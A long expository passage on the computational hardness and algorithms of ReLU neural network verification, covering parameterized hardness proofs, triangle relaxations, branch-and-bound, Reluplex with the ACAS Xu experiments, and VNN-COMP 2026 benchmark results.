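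*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, ICLR 2026; extended September 2026) answered that question. For networks with one hidden layer, it shows that deciding whether the output is positive for some input is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d. With L hidden layers, for any fixed L, the problem is W[L]-hard.

The proof for one hidden layer starts from a version of Clique in which each vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each input encodes a vertex as a number. These numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum of two vertex numbers identifies the pair.

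For each vertex, the network adds the narrow three-ReLU spike from the first section, with height 1 and centred on the vertex's number, in the input for its colour. For each edge, it adds a similar ridge of height 1 where the inputs for its endpoints' colours have the same sum as the endpoints' numbers. The output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 only if all k inputs equal vertex numbers and every pair of those vertices is joined by an edge.

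Suppose vertices 1 and 2 have the first colour, 4 the second and 8 the third, and the edges are 1–4, 4–8 and 2–8. At the input (1, 4, 8), each of the three spikes contributes 1, as do the ridges for 1 + 4 = 5 and 4 + 8 = 12. No edge between the first and third colours has the sum 1 + 8 = 9, so the output is 5. If we add the edge 1–8, the output rises to 6 and vertices 1, 4 and 8 form a clique. Without that edge, no input gives more than 5, because at least one spike or ridge is always missing. After we subtract 5, the output is therefore positive for some input exactly when a clique exists.

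Under the ETH, no algorithm solves Clique in time f(k)·Nᵒ⁽ᵏ⁾. Since the network has as many inputs as the clique has vertices, no algorithm solves verification in time f(d)·Nᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾ either, for any fixed number of layers. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's largest output over a polyhedron within any constant factor is equally hard, because any such approximation would reveal whether the output can be positive.

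### Few inputs and many layers

With two or more hidden layers, the proof uses the layers to evaluate a logical formula. The k inputs encode which variables are true, the first hidden layer decodes them, and each later layer evaluates one level of "and" or "or", so each extra layer raises the problem's complexity class by one step.

If the number of layers is unlimited, a single input is enough to make the problem NP-hard. The input's digits identify which variables in a formula are true. With ten variables numbered 0 to 9, for example, 407 means that variables 4, 0 and 7 are true. One hidden layer extracts the 4 by summing steps that rise from 0 to 1 just below 100, 200, 300 and so on. The network then subtracts 400, and the following layers extract the remaining digits and evaluate the formula. Under the ETH, the exponent of the running time for one-input networks must grow at least in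 proportion to the number of layers.

Froese and colleagues also rule out an algorithm whose exponent grows like L + d instead of L·d, which these two limits would still allow. They do this by dividing the names among several inputs, so that depth and dimension grow together. They conclude that listing the cells, with its exponent of L·d, is optimal up to constant factors in the exponent. They leave open whether an exponent of c·d with c < 1 is possible. Halving an exponent of 30, for example, would turn m³⁰ steps into m¹⁵.

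### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, so their difficulty might disappear if the weights were slightly different. In linear programming, Spielman and Teng showed that small random changes to the numbers make the simplex method's expected running time polynomial, despite its exponential worst case. Their approach, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the instance, adds noise, and averages the running time over the noise alone.

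Soltanalian applied this test to exact ReLU verification in July 2026. The adversary picks a network, and every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noisy values are rounded to a binary grid and limited to between −2 and 2. The input box and the output threshold stay the same. The verifier must answer the noisy query correctly.

The theorem fixes σ at 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Suppose a verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits per weight and 1/σ, whichever network the adversary chose. Then NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most complexity theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, original weights and biases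 between −1 and 1, and at most three inputs per ReLU.

The reduction from 3-SAT described above would fail under this noise, because the outputs for a satisfiable formula and one with a single false clause differ by at most a constant, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false.

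The new network uses four ReLUs per clause. Each of the clause's three literals q contributes ⅔·max(0, q − ½), and the network subtracts max(0, (q1 + q2 + q3 − 1)/3) from their sum. With inputs of 0 and 1, the result is ⅓ for a true clause and 0 for a false one. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so the network needs no separate gadget to force its inputs to those values. For c clauses, the largest output is c/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3c/10 if at most nine-tenths of the clauses can be satisfied at once. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of c/60 on each side.

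This margin grows as fast as the noise. Soltanalian's upper bound on the noise's total effect on the output averages about 0.009·c, while the margin is about 0.017·c. Large deviations from that average are rare, and the probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−c/8), or about 0.0003 for 64 clauses. Anyone with an efficient verifier for noisy networks could therefore solve Håstad's problem by adding the noise to the network and running the verifier on it.

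Soltanalian's computations illustrate why the growing margin matters. They measure the noise level at which the proof's bound fails to guarantee the answer in half of the trials. As the network grew from one block of eight clauses to 128 blocks, this level stayed near 0.0011 when the margin grew too, but fell to 0.0000085 when the margin stayed constant.

The theorem shows that some exact verification queries remain hard on average after a fixed, small amount of noise is added to the worst possible network, so the hardness is not due only to coincidences among the weights. The theorem does not cover noise large enough to erase the original network's structure.

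### Trained networks and typical queries

None of these theorems shows that a trained network is hard to verify. Their proofs construct networks from formulas or graphs, and nothing suggests that training on images or flight data produces such weights. The theorems also concern infinite families of queries, so they give no lower bound on the time needed for any single network. They would remain true even if every query that users ever posed could be answered quickly. Similarly, 3-SAT is NP-complete, but modern solvers settle many industrial formulas with millions of clauses.

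The theorems do not show that typical queries are easy, either. Proving that would require a property that trained networks have and that makes verification fast. Froese and colleagues note that small, sparse weights are not enough, since their one-hidden-layer networks already have such weights. They find it unclear which assumptions would keep the number of regions small and whether trained networks would satisfy them. Soltanalian lists several properties that the noise theorem does not rule out as routes to polynomial time, including a bounded number of unstable neurons and large margins produced by training.

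A designer can also choose a network that is easier to verify. Froese and colleagues mention training methods that guarantee efficient verification and special architectures such as input-convex networks. For input-convex networks, the guarantee covers only queries about whether the output can fall below a threshold.

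## Partial patterns: how one linear program dismisses many cases

Verifiers can still be fast on many of the queries people pose, despite the worst-case results. Such verifiers fix the phases of a few ReLUs, leave the others open, and try to show that no choice of phases for the open ones can give a counterexample. They therefore rarely solve one linear program per activation pattern.

A partial pattern records such a choice. We write it like a full pattern, with a star for each open ReLU. In the running example, 0\*11 means that neuron 1 is inactive, neurons 3 and 4 are active, and neuron 2 is open. If a partial pattern fixes k of the n ReLUs, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ full patterns extend it.

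### The triangle relaxation

Like the program in the NP proof, the linear program for a partial pattern has variables for each pre-activation z and ReLU output a. It uses the same exact constraints as that program for each ReLU the pattern fixes. Because a = max(0, z) is not linear, it uses a relaxation for each open ReLU, which is a set of linear inequalities satisfied by every pair (z, a) that obeys this equation and by some pairs that don't.

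Suppose we know numbers l < 0 < u such that z stays between l and u. The graph of the ReLU on this range consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners, and its sides give the inequalities

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two follow directly from a = max(0, z). For the third, if z ≤ 0, then a = 0, and the right-hand side is nonnegative because z ≥ l. If z ≥ 0, then a = z, and the right-hand side exceeds z by −l·(u − z)/(u − l), which is also nonnegative.

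With l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so tighter bounds shrink it and exclude some of the false pairs.

The mixed-integer translation described earlier leads to the same triangle. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with u and l as its constants. If the switch in this version can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, the constraints on z and a reduce to the three inequalities above.

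### Bounds and stable neurons

The simplest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic, which carries ranges forward through the network. The largest value of a weighted sum comes from taking the top of the range for each positive weight and the bottom for each negative one, and the smallest value comes from the reverse. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. In the running example, this gives:

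| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | −2 | 2 |
| a1 and a2 | 0 | 2 |
| z3 = a1 + a2 − 1 | −1 | 3 |
| z4 = a1 + a2 + 1 | 1 | 5 |

Neuron 4 is therefore active for every input the query allows. A neuron whose phase never changes on those inputs is called stable, and a verifier can fix its phase before searching. Fixing neuron 4 as active removes eight of the 16 patterns and leaves three neurons to consider.

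The number of ReLUs that remain unstable predicts verification difficulty better than network size does. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) gives the example of a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which only 100 need case splits. That network will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need them.

Interval arithmetic can overestimate a neuron's range, and so miss that the neuron is stable, because it treats the neuron's inputs as if they varied independently. It gives z3 an upper bound of 3, but the true maximum is 1 because a1 and a2 can't both be 2 at the same input. Finding the exact range of a neuron deep in a network is as hard as verification, so verifiers use bounds that are correct but loose.

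Stability can also depend on phases chosen earlier, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out. For instance, once neurons 1 and 2 are inactive, z3 equals −1, so neuron 3 must be inactive too. Verifiers therefore recompute bounds during the search, since choosing one neuron's phase may determine the phases of others.

### The pruning rule

The relaxation is useful because of the following rule:

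*If the relaxed linear program of a partial pattern has no solution, then no full pattern that extends it contains a counterexample.*

To prove it, suppose some full pattern extending the partial one contains a counterexample x. Run the network on x and record the value of every z and a. These values satisfy the query's constraints and the equations for the weighted sums. They also satisfy the exact constraints of the fixed ReLUs, because the full pattern gives those ReLUs the same phases. For each open ReLU, z lies between l and u and a = max(0, z), so (z, a) lies in the triangle. The recorded values therefore solve the relaxed program, which contradicts the assumption that it has no solution.

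The proof requires the bounds to be correct, but not necessarily tight, for every input that meets the query's input constraints and the phases fixed so far. If a linear program with 20 of 300 ReLUs fixed is infeasible, it rules out 2²⁸⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸⁴ strings, although many of them may have had empty cells anyway.

If the relaxed program has a solution, the verifier can run the network on the solution's input x to check whether x is a real counterexample. For the query y ≥ 0.9, the relaxed program could return x = (0.5, 0), where the network does output 1. It could also return x = (−1, 0) with a1 = a2 = 0.5 and y = 1, although the network outputs 0 there. Such a false solution is called a spurious counterexample.

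After a spurious counterexample, the verifier makes a case split by picking an open ReLU and replacing the partial pattern with two, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. Every input puts that ReLU in at least one of these phases, so the two new patterns together cover the original. The partial patterns form a tree, and the verifier repeats the process on each branch it has not yet ruled out.

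This search always ends with the right answer. Each split fixes one more ReLU, so no path through the tree has more than n splits. A full pattern leaves no triangles, so its program is the exact one from the decidability argument. If that program has a solution, the answer is sat. If the verifier rules out every leaf, the answer is unsat, because every full pattern extends some leaf. In the worst case the tree has 2ⁿ leaves and the search solves 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 programs, almost twice as many as plain enumeration.

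### The example query in seven linear programs

For the query y ≤ −0.1, the search starts at \*\*\*1, because neuron 4 is stable. The bounds above give the upper sides of the three triangles:

a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1, a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, a3 ≤ 3·(z3 + 1)/4.

The relaxed program has a solution at x = (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1. The triangles allow a1 = a2 = 1.5, which makes z3 = 2 and z4 = 4. They also allow a3 = 2.25, so y = 4 − 4.5 − 1 = −1.5. The network's true output at (1, 0) is 0, so the solution is spurious and the verifier has to split.

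Suppose it splits neuron 3 first. If neuron 3 is inactive, then a3 = 0 and y = a1 + a2, which is never negative. This rules out all four patterns that extend \*\*01. If neuron 3 is active, then y = 2 − a1 − a2. The triangles allow a1 + a2 to reach 3, so y can still be as low as −1.

The verifier next splits neuron 1. The linear program rules out the inactive case at once, but the active case still allows y = −1 at the corner (1, 1), where a2 may be 1 although its true value is 0. Splitting neuron 2 removes this last error.

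| Leaf | Output on the leaf | Bound that rules it out | Full patterns covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| \*\*01 | a1 + a2 | y ≥ 0, because a1 and a2 are never negative | 4 |
| 0\*11 | 2 − a2 | y ≥ 0, because a2 ≤ 2 | 2 |
| 1011 | 2 − x1 − x2 | y ≥ 0, because x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| 1111 | 2 − 2·x1 | y ≥ 0, because x1 ≤ 1 | 1 |

The four leaves cover all eight remaining patterns, so the query is unsat. The search used seven linear programs, one for each leaf and one for each of the three nodes above them, whereas plain enumeration used 16.

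The size of the tree depends on the order of the splits and on the bounds. If the verifier splits neuron 1, then neuron 2, and keeps its original bounds, it must also split neuron 3 in three of the four cases and ends with seven leaves. The exception is the case where neurons 1 and 2 are both inactive, because the third triangle then forces a3 = 0 and so y = 0. If the verifier instead recomputes the bounds after each split, the upper bound of z3 falls from 3 to 1. The third triangle then gives a3 ≤ (z3 + 1)/2 = (a1 + a2)/2, so y = a1 + a2 − 2·a3 is at least 0. The search ends with three leaves, without a split on neuron 3. If the verifier started with the bound z3 ≤ 1, it would need no splits at all.

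### Bound propagation in place of linear programs

This kind of search is called branch-and-bound, after an optimisation method that Land and Doig introduced in 1960. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of it. In their formulation, the verifier minimises an output that is positive exactly when the requirement holds. It can drop a case as soon as it proves a lower bound above zero for the output in that case.

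A lower bound need not come from a linear program solver. Current verifiers usually work backwards from the output, replacing each open ReLU with one side of its triangle, until only the inputs remain. At the start of the example, y = a4 − 2·a3 − 1 and a4 = z4. Replacing a3 with its upper side gives

y ≥ z4 − 1.5·(z3 + 1) − 1 = −0.5·a1 − 0.5·a2.

Replacing a1 and a2 with their upper sides then gives y ≥ −0.5·x1 − 1, which is at least −1.5 on the square. This bound equals the minimum of the linear program here, but it can be weaker in general. Computing it takes only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) can perform for thousands of cases at once. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, explain that linear program solvers mostly run on ordinary processors and would slow such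 a search.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, improves these bounds by adjusting two sets of numbers, which give it its name. The first set concerns the lower side of the triangle. Any line a ≥ α·z with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but some lines give better bounds than others. On the leaf \*\*01, where y = a1 + a2, choosing α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. Choosing α = 0 gives y ≥ 0 and rules out the leaf.

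The second set brings in the inequalities from earlier splits. For the full pattern 1101, the output is y = 2·x1, which has a minimum of −2 over the whole square. But z1 and z2 are nonnegative in this cell, so subtracting nonnegative multiples of them from 2·x1 still gives a valid lower bound:

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0. At a full pattern with a non-empty cell, the best multipliers give the exact minimum, by the duality theorem of linear programming. The search therefore remains complete if the verifier either finds good enough multipliers or, failing that, solves the linear program exactly.

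### Cutting planes from refuted cases

When the verifier rules out a partial pattern, it has proved that no counterexample has that combination of phases. Ordinary branch-and-bound uses this fact only at that leaf. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn it into a linear inequality that applies throughout the tree. This is similar to the clause learning described in the next section.

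Let pᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If a refuted partial pattern has r active neurons among those it fixed by splitting, the inequality is

(sum of pᵢ over its active neurons) − (sum of pᵢ over its inactive neurons) ≤ r − 1.

Only the refuted combination of phases violates the inequality. For the leaf 0\*11, where the splits fixed neurons 1 and 3, the inequality is p3 − p1 ≤ 0. So in any counterexample, neuron 3 can be active only if neuron 1 is. The relaxation lets each pᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, and the inequality can tighten bounds even where neither neuron has a fixed phase. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut.

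An inequality about fewer neurons excludes more activation patterns, so Zhou and colleagues look for phases that are unnecessary for the refutation. At leaf 1011 in the example, neuron 2 is inactive and neuron 3 is active, so y = 2 − a1, which is at least 0 whether or not neuron 1 is active. The verifier can therefore drop neuron 1 and record p3 ≤ p2.

An earlier method took its cuts from a general mixed-integer solver, which often found none in time for large networks. Zhou and colleagues report that their cuts also work on large image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the earlier method did not scale.

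### Choosing which neuron to split

Verifiers choose splits by rules of thumb. A simple rule picks the neuron with the widest range. BaBSR, a widely used rule from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. A third, FSB, tries out promising splits and measures the improvement, which takes more computation per split.

Li and colleagues argue that a verifier should choose which neuron to split by examining the spurious counterexample, the point where its relaxation failed. They compare neuron A, whose pre-activation ranges from −2 to 18, with neuron B, whose pre-activation ranges from −4 to 4. At the counterexample, the pre-activations are 8 for A and 0 for B, and so are the true ReLU outputs. The upper side of the triangle relaxation is 9 for A and 2 for B, which overestimates the outputs by 1 and 2. If both neurons affect the network's output equally, splitting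 B removes twice as much error, although A has the wider range.

Their rule, DRG-BaB, multiplies this gap by the neuron's weight in the current bound. It counts only errors on the upper side, because adjusting α can already reduce those on the lower side. They added it to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four image classifiers. The table gives averages per query.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
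| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 branches, 8.5 s | 996 branches, 9.6 s | 651 branches, 8.4 s |

On average, the new rule beats BaBSR on two networks and loses to it on the other two. A few hard queries dominate these averages. On the Wide network, the median number of branches is 4 for DRG-BaB and 5 for BaBSR, and DRG-BaB is at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the queries.

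No rule that scores one split at a time can guarantee the smallest tree. In the running example, DRG-BaB would split on neuron 3 first, but the three-leaf tree starts with neuron 1.

### Making a network harder without changing its function

If unstable neurons make verification slow, adding some should slow it down even when the network's function stays the same. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, built a tool called ReluSplitter that does this. It takes a stable active neuron with a pre-activation z between l and u, picks a number τ inside that range, and replaces the neuron with three others:

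p = max(0, z − τ), q = max(0, τ − z), a = max(0, p − q + τ).

Since p − q equals z − τ, the last neuron outputs max(0, z), as before. But z − τ can be positive or negative, so the first two neurons are unstable. The tool can also multiply the two pre-activations by constants and undo the scaling in the next layer, which makes some verifiers' bounds less accurate.

In Li and Nguyen's example, a neuron ranges from 3 to 7. With τ = 4.5, the two new pre-activations range from −1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to 1.5. This increases the number of unstable neurons in the network from two to four, and the number of possible phase combinations from four to 16.

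The relaxation also becomes less accurate. If we treat neuron 4 of the running example this way with τ = 3, then at z4 = 3 the relaxed program allows its replacement to output anything from 2 to 4, where before the change it required exactly 3.

Li and Nguyen tested the tool with four verifiers on four sets of queries. On MNIST_FC, a set of fully connected digit classifiers, verifying the altered networks took over five times as long on average. On two sets with convolutional and residual networks, some queries that had taken less than 120 seconds were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds.

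The function is unchanged, so the correct answer to each query stays the same, and the tool is useful for catching wrong answers. But it cannot provide the answer to a query if nobody knew the answer for the original network. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead constructs queries whose answers follow from a mathematical proof, and varies several sources of difficulty.

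### Results from the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* shows what these methods can solve. Three of its benchmarks have appeared earlier in some form. The acasxu benchmark uses the collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, sat_relu uses networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, and relusplitter contains original networks and versions altered by ReluSplitter.

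The last column of the table is for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits.

| Benchmark | Queries | Tools that solved all | Next best | Unsat queries SuperSimple solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 186 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT | CORA, 184 | 54 of 139 |
| sat_relu | 100 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | CORA, 99 | 31 of 50 |
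| relusplitter | 120 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | NeuralSAT and ACT, 108 each | 28 of 96 |

SuperSimple settled a substantial share of the unsat queries in these benchmarks with a single relaxation and no splits. The others needed splits or better bounds.

The acasxu result depends heavily on fast bounds. Each query had a limit of 116 seconds, and all three winning tools ran on machines with a GPU. *Learning to Split* tested a verifier with a learned splitting rule on 170 queries from the same family, with one processor and an hour per query. It left 23 unsolved, while three fixed rules left 25, 27 and 63. Even the learned rule left more unsolved than the winning tools did. These networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input ranges instead of choosing phases, as PyRAT can on small networks.

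The sat_relu networks are built with the kind of construction used to prove that verification is NP-hard. The largest formulas the benchmark allows have 100 variables and 500 clauses, which gives 700 ReLUs and 2⁷⁰⁰ activation patterns. Solving all 100 queries does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns how worst-case solving time grows with network size.

The relusplitter score separates the tools more than the other two scores do. PyRAT solved every acasxu query but only 94 of the 120 relusplitter queries. The score does not measure how much the alterations slow a verifier down, because the benchmark mixes altered and original networks and gives the altered ones three times the time limit.

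Image classifiers trained to be robust remain difficult to verify. On a benchmark of 60 queries about six such networks, selected to include many hard queries, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and no other tool solved more than 33. The benchmark's designer also ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about the same networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 2,994 remained unsolved.

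## Lazy case splitting: Reluplex and learning from conflicts

Branch-and-bound verifiers usually choose a split by estimating how much it will tighten a bound. Reluplex, a 2017 verifier, instead splits on a ReLU only after repeatedly having to fix violations of that ReLU's constraint. It grew out of research on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. A second technique from that research, learning from conflicts, records why a case failed so that the search can avoid similar failures.

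### Eager and lazy splitting

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines two programs. A SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula by choosing which side of each "or" should hold. An arithmetic solver, usually based on the simplex method, checks whether the chosen inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, the SAT solver makes a different choice.

The obvious way to verify a network with such a tool is to write each ReLU as an "or" of its two phases, as in Bollig's logical formula. This is eager splitting, because every ReLU becomes a choice for the SAT solver from the start. The weights appear only inside the inequalities, which the SAT solver treats as labels, so the logical structure alone excludes none of the 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues report that the worst case, in which the solver must check every combination, also occurs in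 practice.

Lazy splitting keeps each ReLU as a single constraint, a = max(0, z), which the current values may temporarily violate. The solver first satisfies the linear constraints, then adjusts the values in any ReLU constraint that is still violated. It splits a ReLU only if these adjustments keep failing, so many ReLUs may never need a split.

### How Reluplex repairs a ReLU

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, its pre-activation z and its output a. The equations of the previous layer determine z, and the next layer uses a. If we set aside the condition a = max(0, z) and keep only a ≥ 0, the query is a linear program.

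The simplex method keeps a table of equations, each of which expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. It also keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but they may lie outside the variables' bounds. Two operations correct them:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones.
- A pivot solves an equation for one of its non-basic variables, which then trades places with the basic variable. No values change, but the solver can now update the variable that used to be basic.

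If a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move in a direction that helps, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex extends simplex with a repair step for any ReLU whose input z and output a don't satisfy a = max(0, z). The step changes either z to match a or a to match max(0, z). If both variables are basic, Reluplex pivots first. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, and correcting them with simplex may break another pair.

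Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with one input x and two ReLUs, whose pre-activations are z1 = x and z2 = −x. The output is y = a1 + a2, which equals |x|. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues describe y as always equal to x, which is true for the inputs in this query but not for negative x.

Each equation of the network gets a helper variable that must equal zero:

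r1 = z1 − x, r2 = z2 + x, r3 = y − a1 − a2.

All variables start at 0, and the helpers start as the basic variables.

| Step | x | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | r3 = 0.5 |
| Pivot r3 with a1, update r3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a1 = 0.5, but max(0, z1) = 0 |
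| Repair the pair by updating z1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | r1 = 0.5 |
| Pivot r1 with x, update r1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | r2 = 0.5 |
| Pivot r2 with z2, update r2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is sat, with x = 0.5. Reluplex made one repair and no splits. In the final values, neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, but Reluplex found them without having to choose either phase.

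### Why the search always ends

Repairs alone might go on forever. Suppose the query for the same network requires y ≥ 1.5 instead. The linear constraints have a solution if we ignore the pairing, for example x = z1 = 1, z2 = −1, a1 = y = 1.5 and a2 = 0, so simplex never reports a failure. But no solution also satisfies both pairs. If Reluplex raises z1 to 1.5 to match a1, x must also rise to 1.5, which is above its limit. Simplex can bring both back to 1, but that breaks the pair again.

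Reluplex therefore counts the repairs of each pair, including the pivots that prepare them, and splits the ReLU when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. One branch adds z ≥ 0, which reduces the ReLU constraint to a = z, and the other adds z ≤ 0, which reduces it to a = 0. Simplex can handle either linear equation without further repairs.

Reluplex terminates for any fixed threshold. Between splits, each open ReLU can be repaired only a limited number of times. Between repairs, simplex takes finitely many steps if it chooses its pivots by a suitable rule. As in branch-and-bound, no path has more than n splits, and a path that fixes all n phases ends in an exact linear program, which simplex decides.

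### Tightening bounds during the search

Reluplex also uses its equations to derive tighter bounds by interval arithmetic. Because pivots rewrite the equations, bounds can propagate in either direction through the network. When y must be at least 1.5, the input limits give z1 ≤ 1 and z2 ≤ 0. So a1 ≤ 1, a2 = 0 and y ≤ 1, which proves the query unsat without a split. In the original query, where y ≥ 0.5, the equation a1 = y − a2 gives a1 ≥ 0.5. Since a1 is positive, neuron 1 must be active, so the constraint on the network's output has fixed a phase in the hidden layer.

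Simplex programs often use bound tightening sparingly because it takes time. In Reluplex, it is worth the time if it avoids a split. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 30 splits on a path.

A further shortcut can speed up the search for a counterexample. If z can fall only slightly below zero, say to −ε, Reluplex can raise its lower bound to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any counterexample it then finds is real. If it finds none, the original query may still be sat, because a counterexample could exist with z between −ε and 0.

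### The ACAS Xu experiments

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 collision-avoidance networks of the ACAS Xu prototype, which have 300 ReLUs each. The networks take up less than 3 MB and replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to strong turns. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

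The first experiment compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. Each solver had four hours for each of eight simple queries about whether some output could reach a given value.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 and Z3 | 0 of 8 each | |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
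| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 s |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

Gurobi was quick on queries that needed no case splits and ran out of time on all the others. Katz and colleagues say the SMT solvers did poorly because they lack direct support for ReLUs and use exact arithmetic, which is slower than the floating-point arithmetic Reluplex used. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of lazy splitting. All eight queries were also satisfiable, so the tests do not show how the solvers compare at proving that no counterexample exists.

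The main experiment covered ten properties. The table shows the first four, which apply to many of the networks. The averages for property 2 cover only its sat answers. The depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over networks.

| Property | Answers | Mean time | Mean splits | Mean maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 41 unsat, 4 timeouts | 9,622 s | 37,131 | 47 |
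| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 35 sat, 1 unsat | 2,355 s | 8,129 | 44 |
| 3. If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 unsat | 670 s | 1,240 | 22 |
| 4. The same, if it is directly ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 unsat | 297 s | 570 | 21 |

Reluplex made 1,522,384 splits on Property 1 over the 41 networks for which it finished, or about 37,000 per network. A complete binary tree of depth 47 has 2⁴⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ leaves, so the search ruled out most branches long before that depth.

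The developers accepted the 35 violations of property 2 rather than treating them as faults, because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory. For property 8, which concerns one network, Reluplex found an input where the network's advice differed from the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

The running time also depended heavily on the size of the input region. Around one test point, Reluplex needed 14,560 seconds to prove that the advisory stayed the same when each input changed by at most 0.1, but only six seconds for changes of at most 0.01. A smaller region usually leaves fewer unstable ReLUs.

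These times are now of historical interest, since three verifiers solved every query in the 2026 acasxu benchmark, which uses the same ten properties.

### Conflict clauses

When a verifier refutes a partial pattern, it can record a conflict clause, which forbids that combination of phases everywhere in the search. If the refuted pattern makes neurons 2 and 3 active, the clause is "neuron 2 is inactive or neuron 3 is inactive". The cutting planes in the previous section use linear inequalities to express the same kind of fact, but a SAT solver can apply the clause without arithmetic. As soon as the search makes neuron 2 active, the solver sets neuron 3 to inactive, which is called unit propagation.

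As with cutting planes, a clause about fewer neurons forbids more patterns. Consider three ReLUs with the pre-activations

z1 = x1, z2 = x2 − 0.5, z3 = −x2 − 0.2.

Suppose the search makes neurons 1, 2 and 3 active, in that order, and finds that the linear program has no solution. The constraints z2 ≥ 0 and z3 ≥ 0 are enough to cause the conflict, because adding them gives −0.7 ≥ 0. A clause that lists only the choices for neurons 2 and 3 therefore forbids both 111 and 011. If the clause also listed neuron 1, it would forbid only 111, and the search would have to refute 011 separately when it reached the branch where neuron 1 is inactive.

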